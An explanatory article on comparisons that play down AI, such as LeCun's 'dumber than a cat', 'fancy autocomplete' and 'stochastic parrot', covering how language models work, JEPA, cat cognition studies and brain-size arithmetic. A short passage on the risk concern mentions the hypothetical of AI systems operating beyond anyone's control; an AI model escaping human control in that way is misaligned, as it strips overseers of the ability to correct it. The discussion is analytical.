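# "Dumber than a cat" and "fancy autocomplete": images that play down what AI can do

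## What is a deflationary image of AI?

A deflationary image of AI is a comparison that presents an AI system as less capable, or less like a mind, than people suppose. Two common ones in public argument compare AI to a cat and to autocomplete. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X to a researcher who was leaving OpenAI and had stressed the need to learn to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun said this was premature when nobody had even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a house cat. Decision Management Community, a trade blog, reprints the post as *Yann LeCun: "Distorted view of reality"*. The date comes from Christopher Mims's October 2024 profile of LeCun in the Wall Street Journal, which Slashdot excerpted under the headline *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

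The other image is autocomplete, the phone feature that guesses the next word of a message. People who call chatbots "fancy autocomplete" mean that a chatbot is the same thing on a bigger scale. The phrase isn't associated with any one person. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin lists variants such as "glorified autocomplete", along with "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" and "high-tech parlor tricks". Some people use the phrase without contempt. Carl Bergstrom's online course for students has a lesson, *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, with a video on how "fancy autocomplete machines" can do so many things so well.

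Both images play down what AI can do, but people use them to make different claims, and evidence that refutes one claim may not affect the other. It helps to sort such images into rankings, mechanisms and classifications.

### Rankings, mechanisms and classifications

A ranking puts the system below something familiar. LeCun's comparison to a cat is a ranking, and so is the investor Mark Cuban's comparison to a dog. Berger (2024), in *Mark Cuban says his puppy is 'smarter than AI is today'*, reports Cuban's view that "smart puppies are smarter than AI is today or in the near future". Testing a ranking requires a scale that covers both things. LeCun offers something like one in the Journal profile, where he credits cats with four things that he says current AI lacks: an inner model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and the ability to plan. Each is a claim about a particular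 ability, so researchers can test it, and a system that clearly had lasting memory or could plan would undermine part of the ranking.

Without such a list there isn't much to test. The linguist Mark Liberman remarked in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) that "smart" covers a lot of ground, and that cats can't summarize the news or cite scholarly articles, real or made up. In October 2024 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports asked its readers about LeCun's view in *AI is "dumber than a cat"*, and two philosophers disagreed. Tim Maudlin agreed that present systems are not very intelligent next to cats. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reasoned that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, was probably smarter than he was, and he was smarter than a cat, so GPT-4o was probably smarter than a cat. He was thinking of how well the model could compete with him in strategic games, while Maudlin was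 using a sense of "intelligent" in which language models have no intelligence at all. Justin Fisher, responding to the same post, thought the comparison ridiculous because cats and language models do completely different things. He suggested comparing cats with Google Maps instead, since both find routes. The cat does better over very small distances, and Google Maps wins easily from New York to Los Angeles.

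A mechanism image describes how the system works and adds, usually with the word "just", that nothing more is going on. For example, Mims reports LeCun's view that today's models are "really just predicting the next word in a text", in a passage that Clark (2024) quotes in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*. We can check the description by looking at how people built the system and what it computes when it runs. The "just" is harder to check, because it usually stands for an unstated list of things that the system therefore can't do. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that comparisons with autocomplete contain some truth but objects that they "smuggle in corollaries", for instance that the model has merely memorized its training text and will fail on anything unlike it. Those corollaries may be right, but they need evidence of their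 own. Similarly, a weather model does "just" step equations for air and heat forward in time, but we can't judge its forecasts from that description.

A classification puts the system in the same class as inert things. Saying that a chatbot is no more a mind than a toaster is one example, and Maudlin made the same kind of claim when he cited the hand calculator and the mechanical loom. Strong performance doesn't refute such a claim. A hand calculator beats any human at arithmetic, and Maudlin still denies that it is intelligent in the relevant sense.

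The evidence that would refute classing AI with toasters depends on which property of toasters the speaker has in mind. If the speaker means that AI, like a toaster, does nothing until somebody starts it, observation can settle the claim. Another commenter on Leiter Reports recalled LeCun often saying that language models sit idle forever if nobody prompts them, whereas an unfed cat becomes steadily more obnoxious. A system that worked for hours after a single instruction, choosing its own next steps, would fit the class badly, though somebody would still have had to start it. If the speaker means that AI, like a toaster, has no experiences, the claim could be true without anyone being able to show it, because there is no agreed test for experience in machines.

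### What a language model is, and what people build from it

Judging the autocomplete image requires some knowledge of how language models work. A language model (often called an LLM, for large language model) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token prediction, it gives each possible next token a probability.

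Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the". The model might give "stove" a probability of 0.6, "table" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (these numbers are illustrative). A small program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks "stove", the text becomes "The kettle is on the stove". The model then computes new probabilities, and the program picks the next token, perhaps "and". Chatbots produce their replies by repeating these steps, and "autocomplete" is a fair description of this process.

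In training, the engineers run the same step on text people have already written, where the true next token is known. If the model gave that token probability *p*, it incurs a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized. The training procedure nudges the weights to lower the average penalty, called cross-entropy, over the whole body of text. Lin stresses that this produces an approximation to how language continues in any given context, including contexts that never occurred in the training text, rather than a table of canned sentences. Once training ends, the engineers freeze the weights, and the model doesn't go on learning from the people who use it.

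The network at this point is a base model, and its behaviour seems odd to anyone who has used a chatbot. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2, a small and old base model, the words "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, it continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", which reads like a history textbook but is false (Rutherford B. Hayes was president and served out his term). When she added a request for iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, producing something about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak predictor even among base models, but base models are trained to continue text, and in most writing a question is not followed by its answer.

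Post-training is the later training that makes a base model follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. In one common form, instruction tuning, engineers train the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, and engineers turn their preferences into a reward signal that trains the model to produce the kind of output people preferred. Both methods change the weights that hold what the model learned in its first training, so Lin objects to the common idea that post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core.

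An assistant is a conversational system that people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It consists of a post-trained model and a lot of ordinary software around it. The software typically adds standing instructions to the user's text, screens some inputs and outputs, and sometimes looks up documents and adds them to the text.

An agent is a language model that people run in a loop with tools, and often with stored notes, so that it can carry out long tasks. The model writes text that the surrounding software treats as a command, such as "search for this" or "run this program". The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts the next tokens from there, which may be another command. In her article, Piper describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a base model that would run easily on her laptop. Within five minutes the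 agent had chosen GPT-2, downloaded it and got it running.

Each call to the model inside that loop is still next-token prediction, as Lin says. Piper disagrees with some of her readers about whether "autocomplete" is still a good description of the whole system.

### Where "stochastic parrot" comes from

The best-known deflationary image, the "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper from an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper criticized the industry's race to build larger models, whereas LeCun made his remark about the cat as a senior figure at one of the companies in that race.

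In "stochastic parrot", "stochastic" means random, because the program picks the next token by chance. The phrase describes how the model works rather than ranking its intelligence against a parrot's. The model stitches together forms of words without reference to what they mean. Bender and colleagues hold that language models don't really understand language, and succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form. They want readers to know this because putting the models' success in context, they write, helps to "reduce hype which can mislead the public and researchers themselves".

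This is a small part of the paper, which is mostly about harm. Bender and colleagues discuss the energy that training uses and who bears the consequences. They argue that text scraped from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, including abusive ones, and that companies gather more of it than they can document. They also worry that readers will find meaning in fluent text that has none. Lin therefore treats "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a broad critique, and says it became a misconception only when people took it out of context and used it as a complete account of what these systems are.

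Piper also argues for retiring the phrase because it described base models at a time when fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) was in its infancy. That isn't quite right. According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning was behind much of the recent progress on benchmarks, and the largest model the paper discusses, Google's Switch-C, already had 1.57 trillion weights. But the systems in its table, such as BERT and GPT-3, date from 2019 to early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Anyone who applies the phrase to a current assistant or agent is extending it and has to argue for doing so.

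### Hype, fear and the risk concern

People use belittling images of AI to counter both hype and fear. Tyler Austin Harper used the autocomplete image against hype in a June 2025 Atlantic article that Piper attacks. He called AI a con and said that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". LeCun used the cat comparison against fear, or at least against urgency. In his post, he called the sense of urgency about controlling AI a badly distorted view of reality. Piper points out that the autocomplete claim, if true, would seem to justify dismissing both Silicon Valley's promises and warnings that AI systems might act against human interests.

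Yet some people who play down what AI can do are alarmed by it, including Bender and colleagues and Maudlin. Maudlin worries that people will take computers to be intelligent in the way that humans or even cats are, put them in charge of important things, and see them fail in ways nobody foresaw.

Here, "the risk concern" means the worry that AI systems could cause large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse means that people do harm with a system on purpose. An accident is a failure that nobody intended. Loss of control, as described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. LeCun's correspondent had this last case in mind, which is still largely hypothetical at any serious scale.

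These three follow the scheme of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, with one omission. The report's categories are malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, which include unreliable systems and loss of control; and systemic risks. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as examples of systemic risks. The risk concern leaves these out. They matter, and Fisher expected lost jobs to do more harm in the near future than most of the other dangers, but Maudlin reasonably replied that any new technology can put people out of work, as the mechanical loom did without anyone thinking it intelligent. Whether AI is smarter than a cat therefore has little bearing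 on job losses.

Maudlin's list for readers of Leiter Reports separates the same three worries. AI might be dangerous because it will soon out-think people, because bad actors will use it, or because it is stupid and someone will put it in charge anyway. He agreed with LeCun about the first. LeCun's often-repeated "complete B.S." was also about that worry. Mims had asked him whether people should fear that AI systems would soon become powerful enough to endanger them.

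## What has Yann LeCun said about cats?

LeCun was comparing AI with animals well before the exchange on X and the Wall Street Journal profile of 2024, and he has continued since. Sometimes he means AI in general, sometimes language models, and in 2026 he has mostly meant robots. What he says animals have and machines lack also varies, from common sense to planning to simply being smart.

People listen to him on this partly because of what he has built. In the late 1980s he developed the convolutional neural network, a design used in today's phone cameras and medical scans, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both worry about AI far more than he does.

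### The remarks in order

In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a press interview from when he was 62 (so between July 2022 and July 2023), LeCun said that intelligent machines don't yet have "as much common sense as a cat". On 5 February 2023 he wrote on X that a house cat has "way more common sense" than any language model and understands the world better. In the same post, which Language Log reprints, he wrote that researchers will have to reach "Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI" before human-level AI, and that they are "nowhere near that", the models' linguistic abilities "notwithstanding". ChatGPT was about two months old at the time, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4.

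LeCun compared AI to a dog at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2023. He said that AI could pass the American bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He concluded that something big was missing if machines were to reach "not just human level intelligence, but even dog intelligence", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2023) reposted. A month later, in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) criticised machine learning as a whole under the title "Machine Learning sucks! (compared to humans and animals)". He complained that some methods need huge numbers of labelled examples and others need "insane amounts of trials", while animals learn new tasks very quickly.

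In early 2024, LeCun's slides used cats to make a point about planning. LeCun (2024) told an audience at the University of Washington in January that "any house cat can plan complex actions", and he used the same line at Harvard in March. The line appeared alongside the examples of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table in one go. In February, he discussed the number of neurons in a cat's brain at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. A press report of that interview, which Climateer Investing (2024) reposted, referred to his "famous" remark that AI has less common sense than a house cat.

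LeCun's broadest version was his May 2024 reply on X, where he wrote of a system "smarter than a house cat" without saying how the cat was smarter. A week after the Journal profile in October, he was specific again. "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat," he told an audience at Columbia University, as reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024).

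More recently he has talked about robots. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him asking, "Where is a robot that's as good as a cat in the physical world?" In the summer of 2026 he told the BBC, in an interview reposted as SigmaLive's *The future of AI*, that no robots are "nearly as good at understanding the physical world as a rat". On 4 July he wrote on X that no robot is "nearly as smart as a house cat". Days later, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he said that machines can't do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

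LeCun's remarks about robots are much easier to defend than his post of May 2024, but they also prove less. A robot may be clumsier than a rat while a language model with no body does skilled work on a computer.

### How headlines widened the claim

LeCun doesn't seem to have said that AI is "not even as smart as a dog". Asked about AI's limits at VivaTech, he talked about systems that learn only from text, and said that machines were missing something they would need to reach a dog's intelligence. CNBC ranked "artificial intelligence" below a dog in its headline but called ChatGPT "barely smarter than a dog" in its opening sentence, which, read literally, puts the chatbot ahead. Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* shows both rankings, one above the other. Some headlines were more careful about which AI they meant, such as ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even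 as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist* and Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023). The distinction matters because LeCun's reason, that the systems train purely on text, doesn't apply to other kinds of AI.

The Journal's headline in October 2024 was "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". "Dumber" isn't in any of the LeCun quotations that Slashdot reprints, and in the same interview he praised what AI had done for Meta in translation and content moderation. Still, the headline wasn't far off, since Mims also reported LeCun's conviction that today's AIs aren't intelligent in any meaningful sense.

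LeCun's comparison with a rat also changed in the retelling. He had spoken to the BBC about robots, but Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) opens with the claim that "the most advanced artificial intelligence systems available today" fall short of a laboratory rat, though only "in one important respect".

LeCun has himself complained about soundbites. In a public interview in July 2025, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic told him that he often called large language models a dead end. LeCun replied that this was "a bit of a fake news due to the soundbite habit", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said they were a dead end only for someone who wanted human-level AI. That is a fair correction, but his cat comparison is a soundbite too, and in May 2024 he left out the qualifications himself.

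### The four abilities

The useful part of the cat comparison is the list of four abilities that LeCun gave Mims: an inner model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning, and planning. Mims paraphrased him as saying that today's leading models have none of these. In July 2025 LeCun gave Thompson practically the same list, but said that language models are "not really capable of doing" these things "to the extent that we'd like". A model that could plan a little would disprove Mims's version but not the later one.

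In LeCun's account, most of the rest depends on the mental model of the world. He told the Columbia audience that a world model is meant to "predict what the outcome of a series of actions is going to be". Suppose a cat on the kitchen floor wants to get on top of the fridge. With a world model, it can foresee, without trying either jump, that a direct one will fall short and that one to the counter will put the fridge within reach.

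Planning is then a search through such predictions. The system starts from the present situation *s₀* and considers possible series of actions *a₁, …, a_T*. The world model *f* predicts each new situation from the last one and the next action, *s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t)*. A cost function *C* measures how far the final situation *s_T* is from the goal, and the system picks the series of actions with the lowest cost. LeCun calls this objective-driven AI. According to *Objective-Driven AI*, Demin's notes on the MIT talk, the system does this optimization when someone uses it, not during training. LeCun also wants the planning to be hierarchical. Someone travelling to another city decides to take the train long before deciding which foot to put on the platform, and a useful planner would have to work at both levels.

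LeCun also sees reasoning as a kind of search. He told Thompson that a language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it spends the same amount of computation on each one. If the answer must be yes or no, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. People, by contrast, can think about a hard problem for a long time.

One reply is that a model can write out hundreds of intermediate steps before its final yes or no, so the computation behind the answer isn't fixed. LeCun partly anticipated this when he said that most human thinking doesn't need to be written down "unless you do mathematics", or perhaps coding. So his objection is that working in words is a poor substitute for imagining scenarios, except in subjects where people think in symbols anyway.

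LeCun uses "memory" for two different things. In an interview that OODA Loop excerpts, he meant working memory, the part of the brain that holds what an animal is thinking about, which he said language models lack. On his slides he asked for persistent memory, in the form of "large-scale associative memories". A language model with frozen weights does have something like a scratchpad, the text in its context window, but that text has a maximum length and is gone when the conversation ends. Notes that an agent saves to a file may count as persistent memory, depending on how strictly one reads the requirement, because they last but don't change the network's weights.

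### Why he thinks predicting text isn't enough

LeCun's oldest complaint is that text leaves out most of what animals know. He said at VivaTech in 2023 that "most of human knowledge has nothing to do with language", and he often adds that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest models have from text. That argument is weaker now that companies also train their models on images, so he has changed it. According to The Next Web, he said at the RAISE Summit that images turned into tokens and mixed with text still miss most of what makes the physical world work.

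LeCun also argues that the method that works for words doesn't carry over to video. A vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If engineers instead train a network to predict a single frame, pixel by pixel, it does best by averaging the possible frames.

LeCun's example of a pen standing on its tip shows why. If the pen is equally likely to fall to the left, at position −1, or to the right, at position +1, and the penalty is the square of the error, then a prediction of *x* has an expected penalty of ½(*x* + 1)² + ½(*x* − 1)², which is *x*² + 1. This is lowest at *x* = 0, so the best-scoring prediction is a pen that doesn't fall. With real video, the same averaging produces a blurry prediction.

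The BBC used the pen example to explain what is wrong with language models, saying they might pick a single direction and would probably be wrong. But this doesn't quite work, because a language model spreads probability over "left" and "right" and can also write that nobody could know. The example is an argument against predicting single frames. Video generators don't have to blur either, because they can invent one plausible future in full detail. LeCun knows this, and told Thompson that "cute looking video" is a very far cry from understanding the physics. The disagreement is about whether a network that produces convincing video has had to learn how things move, which the blur argument doesn't settle.

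He has also argued that errors accumulate because a language model builds on the tokens it has already written. If every token has a probability *e* of being wrong, Demin's notes give the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely correct as (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens and under 1 per cent for 500. LeCun concluded from this that more work on models of this kind wouldn't make them factual. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from a wrong token. The second assumption fails if the model notices a mistake and corrects it in the next sentence.

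### How JEPA is meant to work

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It is easiest to understand through an example, such as a video clip of a bottle falling off a table.

1. The system splits the clip into a part it can see, say the early frames, and a part that it must predict, the later frames.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the early frames into a list of numbers, an embedding, that describes them in the abstract. An encoder does the same for the later frames.
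3. Another network, the predictor, receives only the embedding of the early frames and tries to guess the embedding of the later ones.
4. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the distance between the guess and the real embedding.

The system never has to draw the later frames. If the splash is too chaotic to predict, the encoder lowers the penalty by leaving out the droplets and keeping what can be predicted, such as the bottle ending up on the floor. LeCun gave Thompson the example of the hall where the audience was sitting, which he couldn't see. He could guess that most seats were taken, but not what everybody looked like or what the carpet's texture was.

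Because the encoders can discard detail, they could turn every scene into the same list of numbers. Prediction would then be perfect, but the encoders would have learned nothing, so training needs an extra safeguard against this. How well JEPA works depends a good deal on what the encoders keep.

A JEPA can plan only if its predictor receives a proposed action along with the current embedding, which makes the predictor the function *f* in the planning scheme above. Meta's researchers built such a predictor into V-JEPA 2-AC, which they trained further on robot videos and then used to plan the movements of robot arms, according to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025).

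LeCun's JEPA learns by predicting, just as a language model does, but he disagrees with the rest of the industry about what to predict. Not all researchers who want world models accept his argument against generating pixels. The BBC lists Google DeepMind's Genie and the London company Wayve's Gaia as work on world models, and both generate video.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

In November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving Meta after 12 years. By LeCun's account at the RAISE Summit, Zuckerberg had supported the work on world models. But during 2025 Meta focused on catching up with its rivals on language models, led by people who believed making these models bigger would produce human-level AI. LeCun disagreed, and he also thought the early customers for world models would be factories, power plants and drug manufacturers, which Meta doesn't sell to.

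His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), has its headquarters in Paris. It is named after the term he promoted at Meta in place of "artificial general intelligence", which he dislikes because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. Smith (2025) reported in December, before the company launched, that he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. The company says it aims to build systems that understand the world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan, which are the abilities LeCun says cats have. He told the BBC that AMI Labs would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and hoped to see it in industrial use in 2027.

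LeCun now has a large financial interest in language models falling short. That's a reason to check his claims, but not much of a reason to think he invented them to serve that interest, since he was already making them while his employer was building language models. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He had used the same phrase for the fear of AI in the Journal interview.

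### What he concedes about code

In 2026 LeCun has spoken more favourably about language models' ability to write code, and he has never called them useless overall. He told Wired, as quoted by The News International, that they are "becoming really good at generating code" and will probably become useful wherever code can help, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". At VivaTech in June he called them superhuman at translation and at some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He told the BBC that coding, mathematics and writing are well-defined, predictable problems. At the RAISE Summit, he said the same models are "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data.

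The concession fits most of his theory. Code consists of discrete symbols, and he had already told Thompson that mathematics and perhaps coding are special cases in which people think on paper. The concession doesn't affect the claim that robots understand the physical world less well than a rat does.

The concession is hard to reconcile with his argument that mistakes pile up. By that formula, a model could get a 1,000-token program right half the time only if it got fewer than one token in a thousand wrong. Either the models are that accurate or they can recover from errors, and each possibility weakens the claim that long answers must go wrong. The concession also makes it harder to say that language models have no reasoning or planning at all, since writing a long program usually takes some of both. LeCun replied to the BBC that the models accumulate knowledge and "regurgitate" it without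 an underlying understanding, much as he had told Mims in 2024.

His overall view hasn't changed. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models are "very limited" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026, in French). Two weeks later, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was no more worried about human extinction than before.

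## Can a machine's intelligence be measured against a cat's?

Psychologists have tested cats for some of the four abilities that LeCun credits them with, but the results are patchy. Researchers have studied cats much less than dogs, and cats are hard to motivate.

### What cats do in experiments

Many of the experiments concern object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when out of sight. In the easy version, the experimenter hides food or a toy behind a box while the cat watches, and the cat passes if it looks there. In *What's inside your cat's head?*, a review of the research, Vitale Shreve and Udell (2015) report that cats readily solve this. In the hard version, the experimenter carries food in a container behind a screen, secretly leaves the food there, and shows the cat the empty container. A cat that works out what happened will look behind the screen. In most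 studies cats don't look there, whereas human children learn to do so between 18 and 24 months.

In 1992 the researcher Dumas made the hard version more like hunting. The cat looked through a clear part of a screen, saw a piece of food on a transparent string and set off towards it. When the cat passed behind an opaque part, Dumas used the string to move the food to a hiding place, so the cat had to anticipate where it had gone, as it would with a mouse. The 19 cats succeeded in an average of 8.57 trials out of ten. But critics say the cats may just have learned to associate a place with food, according to Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025) in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*.

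Forman and colleagues tested 18 cats in their own homes and found even the easy version difficult to run. The cats found the toy in only 16 of 36 trials, but they made no attempt in 15 of the other 20. In the 21 trials where a cat did go to the two boxes, it looked in the right one first 15 times. The low score is therefore probably due more to motivation than ability.

Forman and colleagues also staged an impossible event. Someone put the toy in one of the boxes, held up a folder to block the cat's view, and either swapped the boxes or pretended to. The toy then came out of the expected box or the wrong one. Infants and dogs tend to look longer at things that defy their expectations, but the cats approached or touched the toy's box in only 11 of the 36 impossible trials, compared with 24 of the 36 ordinary ones. The cats seem to have noticed a difference, but the researchers couldn't tell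 whether this reflected what the cats understood or what interested them.

Cats have done badly at a test of cause and effect. In a 2009 experiment, 15 cats learned to get food by pulling a string attached to it. The experimenters then laid out two parallel strings, with food on the end of only one, and no cat consistently chose the right string. With two crossed strings, one cat consistently chose the wrong one, perhaps because its near end lined up with the food, and the rest chose at random. Vitale Shreve and Udell report that the experimenters suspected the cats may have liked pulling string whether or not they got food.

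The most encouraging result for cats comes from *There's no ball without noise* (2016), in which Saho Takagi and colleagues tested whether cats infer a hidden object from its noise. They built a box with an electromagnet that could hold three metal balls still, so they could shake it silently with the balls inside, or rattle it and then turn it over without anything falling out. Each of 30 cats, all living in Japanese cat cafés, saw the four combinations of rattle or silence followed by balls or no balls falling out. If cats make the inference, they should look longer when the sound and the outcome don't match. On the whole they did, and Takagi and colleagues concluded that cats have a "causal-logical understanding" of sounds.

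That is a strong conclusion to draw from how long a cat looks at a box. In *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), posted on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne pointed out that after a rattle, the cats inspected the box for about as long whether or not the balls fell out. If the missing balls had surprised them, they should have looked longer when nothing fell out. He thought the experiment gave some support to the idea that cats link a sound with an object, but that talk of understanding gravity went too far. One of his readers suggested that an object emerging in silence might interest a cat because stealthy prey behaves that way.

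How well cats do on memory tests varies with the task. Vitale Shreve and Udell describe an experiment in which researchers hid an object and held the cat back before letting it search. The cats' success rate fell quickly over delays of up to ten seconds and was only slightly above chance after a minute. In another task, cats had to remember a sample and later choose the picture that matched it, or the one that didn't. They reached 80 per cent correct over 100 consecutive trials with delays of up to ten minutes. Other researchers have trained cats to tell two dots from three, and found that cats can distinguish 5 seconds of confinement from 20.

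Vitale Shreve and Udell don't list planning among the areas in their review. LeCun's line that any house cat can plan complex actions therefore rests mostly on watching cats, which is reasonable evidence. Anyone who has seen a cat work out a route to the top of a wardrobe has seen something that looks like planning. But skilled movement doesn't always require understanding. Another of Coyne's readers imagined a cat and a robot that both jump accurately through hoops, the cat by practice and the robot by solving the equations of motion. On the Moon, the robot would get through on its first jump, while the cat would overshoot until it had relearned how hard to push. By that standard, much of what a cat knows about physics may be habit refined by practice.

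### Is a language model the size of a cat's brain?

At the Dubai summit in February 2024, LeCun also compared the size of AI models with that of a cat's brain. In a calculation reprinted on Language Log, he multiplied a cat's roughly 800 million neurons (nerve cells) by 2,000 to get 1.6 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He treated synapses as the equivalent of a model's parameters (its weights). The press report of his remarks put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters and relayed a rumour that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion in all. LeCun said that "maybe we are at the size of a cat" and asked why these systems weren't as smart as one. He answered that something conceptually big is missing.

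Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, estimated that a cat's brain has 1,215 million neurons, including about 250 million in the cerebral cortex and 943 million in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. They dissolved brain tissue in detergent, counted the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid, and used a stain to tell neurons from other cells. They counted the neurons in half of one cat's brain and doubled the result. Their counting errors were under 10 per cent, but one animal gives little indication of how much cats vary.

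The table gives some of their other counts, which leave out the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell. The human figures come from the review article *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain (millions) | Neurons in the cerebral cortex (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1,215 | 250 |
| Raccoon | 2,148 | 438 |
| Dog | 2,253 | 528 |
| Lion | 4,667 | 545 |
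| Brown bear | 9,586 | 251 |
| Human | 86,000 | 16,000 |

LeCun's figure of 800 million neurons matches neither the total for the cat's whole brain nor the total for its cortex. With his number of synapses per neuron, the whole brain would have about 2.4 trillion synapses and the cortex about 0.5 trillion, so the parameter count for a cat could differ by a factor of five depending on which parts of the brain are included. The number of synapses per neuron adds further uncertainty, since Jardim-Messeder and colleagues counted cells, not connections.

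The comparison depends on whether we count all of an animal's neurons or only those in its cortex. The bear has almost eight times as many neurons as the cat, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex is nine times as heavy as the cat's but has no more neurons. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues have proposed that primates' large numbers of cortical neurons give them a cognitive advantage. If cortical neurons are the ones to count, and the rumour about GPT-4's size was right, GPT-4 had more than three times as many parameters as a cat has cortical synapses.

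Even if we could count synapses exactly, they wouldn't be equivalent to parameters. A parameter is one number, which the model multiplies by a signal before adding the result to others. A synapse is a junction between cells, and its effect can depend on the signals that have just passed through it and on where it sits on the receiving cell. Liberman wrote on Language Log that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is a much more complicated system than a parameter. He said it wasn't clear how much this complexity matters, though there were reasons to think it probably does.

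One of Liberman's readers argued in the machine's favour that much of a cat's brain is used to keep its heart beating and coordinate its legs, while all of a language model's parameters can be used for language. Liberman replied to a similar comment that LeCun was talking about neural networks in general, which also process images and sound and increasingly control robots.

These objections weaken LeCun's conclusion more than his arithmetic. He argued that because the models match a cat's brain in size but not in ability, they must be missing an idea. But if one synapse is equivalent to 100 parameters, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is effectively a hundredth of the size of a cat's brain, and someone who believes in making models bigger can reply that it's too small. LeCun may be right that a new idea is needed, but these numbers don't show it. Size also doesn't explain what the models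 are already good at, since GPT-3.5 could write an essay with about a ninth as many parameters as LeCun's cat had synapses.

### Four years of seeing against all the text online

LeCun's calculation about data has lasted longer, and he was still using it in 2026. The fullest version is in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun says training on text alone can never bring AI to human-level intelligence"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. LeCun starts with 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he says is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 trillion bytes, which he rounds to 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴.

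He then considers a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours (11 hours a day), or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the largest language models get from text.

LeCun also often says how long it would take a person to read all that text. IT之家 reports his figure as several thousand years, and The Next Web reports it as about 400,000. The second is about right, since someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 450,000 years to read 20 trillion words.

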